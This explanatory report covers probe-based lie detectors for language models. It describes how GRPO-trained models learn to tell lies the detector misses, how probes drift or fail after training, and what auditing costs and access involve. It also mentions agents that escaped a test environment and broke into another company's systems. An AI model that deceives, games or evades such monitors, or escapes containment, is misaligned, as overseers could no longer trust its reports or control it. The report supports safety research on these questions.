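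Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated human labellers choose between the answers to the rest. The labellers liked lies if they didn't notice them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The chance of preferring the truth was:

P(truth preferred) = exp(truth's points) ÷ [exp(truth's points) + exp(lie's points)]

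This gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of being preferred to the truth and a detected one a 12% chance. The detector reduced the average incentive to lie but left a reward for lies it missed.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices with two algorithms. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes eight new answers to each prompt, and a second model trained on the labellers' choices scores them. GRPO therefore gives the model far more chance to discover what earns a high score. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, next to the original:

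| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all the runs, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The team's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), reports a rate below 25% when the detector caught more than 80%. DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and their lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

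A simple calculation shows why the GRPO result is worrying. If a model can't tell which of its lies the detector will catch, and the detector catches a share t of them, a lie is worth on average:

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer scores 1 point, so honesty scores higher on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. The detector in the second row of the table caught 57% of lies, yet the model lied almost every time. The model must have learned to favour lies that the detector would miss. In the trained models that lied, the detector used in training missed nearly all the lies.

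Staying close to an honest model also helped. GRPO subtracts a penalty as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model:

score = reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference model had been fine-tuned on the preferred answers and rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the rate of lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, raising β made much less difference.

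Cundy and Gleave recommend using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed answers where possible, keeping the model close to a trusted honest one, and keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) confirms in a more realistic coding task that training against a detector can lead a model either to become honest or to evade the detector, and that the model's representations drift even when the reward doesn't include a detector.

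These thresholds are unlikely to carry over exactly to other models. The experiment used one dataset, a formula in place of human labellers, and models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers used a better scoring model with GRPO, they needed a more accurate detector to keep the trained model honest. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses, although detectors get somewhat more accurate as models get larger.

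A developer could also meet the recommended threshold of catching 90% of lies in testing but miss most of the lies that matter. On this same dataset, Adam-Day and colleagues' detector separated lies that a prompt had asked for from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it barely recognised lies that the model told spontaneously.

### Where to put the check

The safest way to use a detector is to keep it out of training and only check finished models with it. Suppose 4 of a developer's 20 training runs would produce an honest model, and the detector passes 90% of honest models and 20% of dishonest ones. On average, 3.6 honest models and 3.2 dishonest ones pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being honest, up from 20% before the check. If the developer instead rewards models for passing during training, and the dishonest ones learn to pass as often as the honest ones, a model that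 passes still has only a 20% chance of being honest.

A developer who keeps the check out of training can use it only to reject a bad model and try again. If every run has the same fault, rejecting models will never produce an honest one. If the developer keeps adjusting the training method based on which models pass, they will still end up training against the check, though more slowly than if it were part of training.

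Another option, used in Probe-SD, is to run the check only once, to label the training data. The model never receives a score for new answers, so it has little opportunity to search for ones that the probe misjudges, though it still learns the probe's mistakes. Labelling only once isn't enough to ensure safety. Cundy and Gleave also used their detector only for labelling, but their GRPO models still learned to evade it because the scoring model had learned to imitate the detector's labels.

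*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal check to compute the training reward, in order to reduce made-up claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another probe scores the retraction or correction. During training, scoring uses activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's own activations cannot directly affect the score.

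The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes, because the model's corrections then become part of the text and make it more careful in what it writes next. Without the probes, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original. It made almost as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims overall.

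The main attraction of using probes to supply the reward is their low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches would have cost about $344,064. The probes still worked on the trained model's activations, which suggests that the model had learned to correct claims rather than to fool the probes.

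This is the best evidence here that an internal check can work inside a reward, but it comes from one model and 360 training steps, and the researchers warn that more training could change the outcome. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the grades for the final model. The researchers checked many of its judgements by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could have affected both. The task was to correct false claims, which an outsider can look up, and it would be harder to tell whether the method had worked if the task were for a model to report its own motives.

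A developer can also use one instrument for training and another for the audit. This works only if the two instruments make different mistakes, so the audit should use different examples and labels, and preferably a different method. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends using its internal readout in an audit only alongside other checks.

Labelling the data once is reasonable for stated confidence, because the developer can still test the result independently against an answer key. Beliefs and motives often have no answer key, so a developer who trains on the only working check has no independent way to test the result.

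### Refitting the probe after training

Even a check that isn't used in training can stop working as the model changes. Dingeto found that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and concludes that anyone who monitors such a model has to recalibrate regularly. Adam-Day and colleagues didn't find this problem. Refitting their lie detector on the trained models' activations barely changed its results for either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.3-70B. How quickly a probe goes out of date evidently depends on the model and the training, so developers have to measure it each time.

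Refitting can restore a probe that has stopped working. In an experiment from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe gradually stopped flagging harmful outputs during fine-tuning, although a newly trained probe could still have distinguished them from harmless ones. A drop in flags might therefore mean either that the model has improved or that the probe has stopped working.

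But a refitted probe isn't always better. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared a refitted truth probe with a frozen one. Both were perfect on new examples in which the model did as it was told. On the same set of deceptive trials, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986, while the refitted one had 0.080, which is far below chance and means it ranked almost everything backwards. Researchers would miss this failure if they validated the probe only on the obedient examples, as they normally would. Probes fitted on a mixture of obedient and deceptive contexts avoided the problem. Developers should therefore keep the old probe, fit the new one on varied examples, and compare both on known lies from the new model.

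The position a probe reads from also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship still worked after the model's later training. Probes that read the activations over the text itself worked about as well as before, but at the position where the model forms its answer, authorship became harder to read in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A probe on a user's question may therefore hold up better after further training than one on the model's answer, though nobody has shown this for confidence or honesty.

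### Cost and access

Running a probe costs almost nothing compared with running the model. The expensive part is finding examples to train it on. Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the number of answers that careful reviewers would have to read:

reviews = lies needed for training ÷ lie rate + answers × share flagged

Suppose 1% of 60,000 answers are lies, and the detector needs 100 lies for training. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 answers to find them. If the detector then caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers, reviewers would read about 1,070 more answers that it flagged. Checking the same total number of answers at random would catch only about 18% of the lies. When half of the answers were lies, as in the researchers' own dataset, the detector had no clear advantage over random checks.

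Developers can record their own models' activations, but outsiders usually can't. Companies are reluctant to give auditors this access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, which gives developers and auditors room to negotiate. For three of their four models, a single layer provided nearly all of the benefit for detecting lies, so a company might not have to reveal much. For Mistral's model, detection kept improving with deeper layers.

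An auditor who receives activations also needs to know that they are genuine. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect substitutions, using 1,500 small classifiers and a simulated developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifiers' yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05. More access made substitution easier to detect, but detection was still far from certain, and the test covered only classifiers with five inputs.

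In practice, outside investigators may get much less. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Under those terms, they could not have tested a claim that a probe had found the model honest.

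A company that wanted others to believe such a claim could publish the probe's error rates on several kinds of lie, say whether it had used the probe in training, and let an outsider run new prompts through the model. The FAR.AI team complains that outside researchers don't know which properties of a lie detector matter most to the companies, such as its speed or its rate of false alarms.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people are unlikely to take strong and expensive measures on internal evidence alone, even if it is genuine. It accepts that such evidence has other uses: developers can test possible fixes against a detector, and employees who trust the detector can change what they do. When a probe flags a model's denial, developers should therefore look for situations in which the model acts on what it denied, because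 anyone can check a transcript of that behavior.
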